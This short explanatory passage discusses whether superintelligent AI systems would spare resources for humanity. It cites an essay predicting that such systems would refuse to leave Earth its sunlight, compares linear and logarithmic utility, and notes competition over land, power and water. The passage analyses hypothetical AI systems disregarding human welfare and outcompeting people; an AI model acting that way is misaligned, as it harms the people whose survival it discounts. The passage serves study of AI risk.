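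Providing for people could take very little of AI systems' resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with collectors, and calculates that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce their energy by about 0.000000045 percent. The essay still predicts that they would refuse. It compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and argues that a sacrifice being small is not by itself a reason to make it.

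A very small concern for people could change that, depending on how the AI values resources. If its satisfaction from each goal rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, it does best by giving each goal a share equal to its weight. A weight of one billionth on human welfare would then be enough to provide the sunlight twice over. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the AI does best by spending everything on the goal with the largest weight, and people would get nothing even with a weight of 49 percent.

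The rivalry would probably begin on Earth rather than across the solar system. Farming uses nearly half of Earth's habitable land, and people and computers would draw on the same electricity and water. While they shared these resources, a rival that set aside enough for everybody could fall behind one that did not.
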